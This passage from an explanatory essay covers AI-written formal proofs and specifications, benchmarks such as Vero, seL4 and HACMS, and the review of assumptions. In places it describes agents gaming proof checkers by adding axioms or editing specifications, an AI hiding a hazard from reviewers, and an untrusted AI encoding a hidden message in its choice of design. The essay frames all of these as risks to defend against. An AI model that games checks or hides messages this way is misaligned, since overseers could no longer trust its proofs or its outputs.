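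General models have therefore at least caught up on this kind of problem, and the cheapest perfect score cost about a seventeenth of AlephProver's. The benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading systems. Good software around a general model still helps on harder problems. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) used planning, checking and proof-writing agents with no special training. The system proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, but only 10 of 23 theorems from doctoral qualifying exams, where the best published open-source system had proved eight.

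ARIA cancelled its specialised provers in November 2025, relying on a forecast that general models would soon do the same work. That forecast has turned out well for proofs. These results don't show whether it holds for the other half of the cancelled work, training AI to write the world models.

### Certificates that a network learns

Ammann's 2026 thesis warns that an ordinary proof may be infeasible for a neural network that controls a power grid, and proposes learned certificates instead. The certificate, which engineers call a Lyapunov function, gives every state a score that must fall at each step until the system settles where it should. A neural network can learn this function from examples. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches for any state from which the score doesn't fall.

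Take two connected tanks, where x is the lower tank's distance from its target level and y is the upper tank's. At every step the controller halves both errors, but the upper tank's error also flows into the lower tank:

next x = x/2 + y, and next y = y/2.

Suppose the network first proposes the score |x| + |y|. The solver returns the state x = 0, y = 1 as a counterexample. The next state is x = 1, y = 0.5, so the score rises from 1 to 1.5. After training on this case, the network proposes |x| + 4|y|. The next score is now at most

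|x|/2 + |y| + 2|y| = |x|/2 + 3|y|,

which is never more than three-quarters of the current score. The solver finds no counterexample because none exists, and both errors shrink towards zero from any starting point.

This system has only two variables, and its certificate fits on one line. If one neural network represents the score and another controls the tanks, the solver has to analyze both networks at every possible state. That is still easier than finding the certificate, but it can take a lot of computation, and the amount rises quickly with the number of variables. Ammann presents the power grid as a goal that no one has achieved.

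The solver is also much larger than a simple proof checker, so people who trust it lose some of the advantage of a small checker. Some solvers avoid this problem by producing a proof in a standard format that a smaller program can check.

### Proofs about whole programs

The mathematics problems are short and self-contained, whereas a control system has many parts that depend on one another. Benchmarks for software proofs are also less settled. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes two of them. When DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, came out, Claude 3 Opus filled in the missing proof steps for 68% of them, and later systems did substantially better. On a newer set of more than 12,000 problems, the reported pass rate in Lean was 27% at release.

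General models lead here too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared provers on small verified programs, including 183 tasks from the VERINA benchmark that had passed an audit. Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds tools to the general coding agent Claude Code, proved 159 of them. Claude Code with a simpler set of Lean tools proved 136, and Aristotle proved 132.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task with 43 collections of interdependent code, based on real projects including cryptographic protocols and distributed systems. Each collection fixes the names and types of its functions and specifies what they must do. The agent must write the functions and prove that they meet every specification. The collections contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total.

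The best of four model configurations completed 27 of the 43 collections, and all four failed on ten. An agent gets no credit for a collection until it has proved every specification. The agents failed mostly on properties that depend on several modules. They tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas, and on harder collections they often rewrote one function in a way that broke proofs elsewhere. Stronger models have come out since August and may already be able to complete more of the collections.

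Both Vero and ProofBench also have to stop agents from getting around the checker. A prover that can add its own axioms could simply assume that the tank never overflows, so both benchmarks check which axioms each proof uses. Ye and colleagues also copy the agent's work into a fresh set of files, in case the agent has edited the specifications, and look for definitions that would make a proof trivial.

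Some Lean proofs run compiled code, so they depend on the compiler as well as on Lean's small core. Vals AI at first rejected these proofs but now accepts them, because its instructions had never ruled them out. The change moved seven models' scores by one problem each. This hardly matters on a benchmark, but the operators of a power station would want to know which programs their proof depends on.

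### What human proofs cost and what they achieved

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the whole effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of C code and was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives a later total of 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11.

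HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the verified flight software mentioned earlier, began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and took control of a small quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks, and that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but failed to break in.

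In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. They extended the test to a Boeing helicopter and gave the attackers full control of the Linux side from the start, but the attackers could not get out of it. During one quadcopter flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working. The team had verified only the part of the software that protected the rest.

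These tests support the claim that proofs about software can hold up against capable opponents, though they excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. If AI can now do most of the proving, computing time might replace the 11 person-years of work, but the researchers also had to decide what to prove.

Fisher and colleagues describe another case, CompCert, a verified compiler that turns C code into machine instructions. Its author spent three person-years on it. In 2011, a tool that generates random test programs found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert. Six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no error in the verified middle of the compiler. CompCert's few bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct.

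### Specifications that ask for the wrong thing

A specification can fail in several ways. A requirement can be vacuous, meaning it is true only because it never applies. In a model where the level cannot exceed 10, "If the level exceeds 10, the alarm sounds" is true even if the alarm is broken. Two requirements can contradict each other, for instance if one says the valve must be open at level 8 and the other says it must be shut. Or the specification can leave out something that matters, even if everything in it is correct.

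Omissions from a specification are the hardest errors to notice. One specification in Vero, for a simple bank, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. On its own, this would permit a program that also deletes every other customer's account. Ye and colleagues therefore constrain each function with several specifications that interact.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a flawed specification that expert reviewers labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written it for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies that. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

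Powerful proof search makes such gaps in a specification more dangerous. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. That is sensible when the specification is complete, but with the faulty list specification, the easiest program to prove correct is the useless one, and its proof would pass every check.

### How well do reviewers find the mistakes?

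Lahiri describes a way to measure the quality of a specification before anyone has written the program, using only examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete to the extent that it rejects altered ones. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. GPT-4's specification accepts it, so it is sound on this example. But of the altered outputs [2], [2, 5] and the empty list, it rejects only [2, 5]. The corrected version rejects all three.

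In the evaluation Lahiri reports, these measurements exposed three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. The human reviewers had missed all five. But the measurements depend on the examples, and the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that programs really make.

Provers can help find contradictions. In Vero, an agent may submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference program violates it. During the benchmark's construction, this method uncovered several errors that manual review of every translated definition and specification had missed. It can't find a specification that requires too little, because a program can satisfy it.

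These counts come from benchmarks, where researchers look unusually hard for mistakes, so they don't give a general error rate for machine-written specifications. But they do show that careful human review is not enough by itself, even for short pieces of code.

People check code more accurately when the software shows them well-chosen examples of what it might do. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and then finds inputs for which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output, and the user says whether the output is right. For example, the user might see [2, 2] as the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user says this is wrong, TiCoder eliminates every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder,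 compared with 40% without it, and they found the work less demanding with the tool.

This is a large effect, but the study was small and used short functions. It also concerned what the users wanted, which they already knew. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right. But users can be wrong about the world, and may all agree, mistakenly, that a tank never receives more than 2 units of water per step. Reviewers can test such an assumption only by taking measurements or asking someone who knows the system.

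### Review tools the programme wants

ARIA has funded work on tools for this kind of review, and Ammann's thesis lists what these tools should do. Some would help people write models and specifications, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text. Others would draw out requirements that the people affected have not put into words, perhaps because each knows only part of the system.

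To help with auditing, the software would look for hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples and show them to the reviewer. In the tank example, a good tool would show that every proof depends on the 2-unit limit and prompt the reviewer to consider what happens at 3. It would also record where the limit came from and who last changed it, and direct the reviewer's attention to the limit instead of the arithmetic.

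Ammann hopes that a small team could then supervise a much larger group of AI agents. She describes these as capabilities she wants to see developed, so it is too early to judge whether they work. People would also have to trust the tool that selects what they look at. If the same AI writes the model and chooses the edge cases, it may overlook the same storm in both tasks, or hide it. Having a different AI choose the edge cases would reduce this risk, although two systems trained on similar text may miss the same things.

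A proof that a company sends to a regulator may be valid but apply to an earlier version of the software or to a different valve. Ammann wants proofs to come with good evidence that they describe the right system, in some cases without revealing the company's designs. That would save the regulator from repeating the verification, but someone would still have to compare the model with the equipment.

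### Are the assumptions short enough to read?

Experience with software largely supports Dalrymple's view that people can read a proof's assumptions even when they can't follow the proof. People can read seL4's top-level specification instead of its 3,500 pages of proof. The specification is about 4,900 lines long, or 2.5% of the length of the original proof. A compiler's specification is even shorter, since it mainly has to state that the machine code does what the source code describes. Fisher and colleagues think this is one reason the CompCert compiler took so much less work than seL4.

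Even so, 4,900 lines of formal logic is a lot to get right. The seL4 team made about 300 changes to the specification during the first stage of the proof, many because the proof attempt had exposed bugs. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof might make such changes within minutes. People would then have to work out which changes corrected a mistake and which merely made the proof easier.

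The amount of reading also grows with the system. Vero has an average of 63 specifications per collection. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 10.5 hours for an average collection, which is manageable. But if each specification independently has a 1% chance of being wrong after review, the chance that at least one of the 63 is wrong is about 47%. Many such errors would be harmless, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

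One remedy is to find more general specifications. Lahiri describes a system that looks for class invariants, properties that a whole module must always preserve, and says that a single good one can replace hundreds of separate requirements. Similarly, the tank's boundary, "the level never exceeds 9", covers every sequence of inflows. This works well when the system has a unifying rule, but a grid's list of lines and relay settings has none. Even the machine-written model of one Atari game was more than 4,000 lines long.

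CompCert also shows that finding a mistake in a readable assumption may take experiments. Its faulty hardware model was explicit and anyone could have read it, but a program that generated random tests found the error. For a physical system, the experiments are slower and more expensive than six years' worth of compiler runs.

Dalrymple accepts a version of this limit. He told The Cognitive Revolution that safety cases of this kind are possible for narrow applications where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. With good tools, people can come close to auditing small, well-understood pieces of software that reliably. Nobody has yet shown that they can do so for an AI-written model of a physical plant.

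### Tasks with only one right answer

Even a correct specification usually leaves the AI some choice. If 1,024 designs for a protective mask all meet the requirements, an untrusted AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice of design. More complicated products leave room for much longer messages.

Dalrymple would remove the AI's choice between equally good designs. After the mask's cost, weight and efficiency, the specification would list perhaps 50 more criteria in order of priority, such as the smoothest surface and the most even curvature, each to break any ties that remained. The AI would have to prove that exactly one design ranks best, and could then only deliver that design or refuse. He would keep the AI isolated from the outside world while it worked.

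His personal estimate that such tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP describes what would be possible in principle if people had enough time to write all the specifications. He calls this a lot, but much less than AI could do without the restriction.

The extra criteria give reviewers more to read and can also affect safety. If a storm brings the tank 3 units per step, valves that drain 3, 4 or 5 units per step are all adequate. Requiring the smallest adequate valve leaves only the 3-unit one. But if wear later reduces the valve's flow by 1 unit, a 3-unit valve can no longer keep up with the storm, while a 5-unit valve still can. Reviewers would have to notice that the tiebreaker had removed the safety margin and add it to the requirements.
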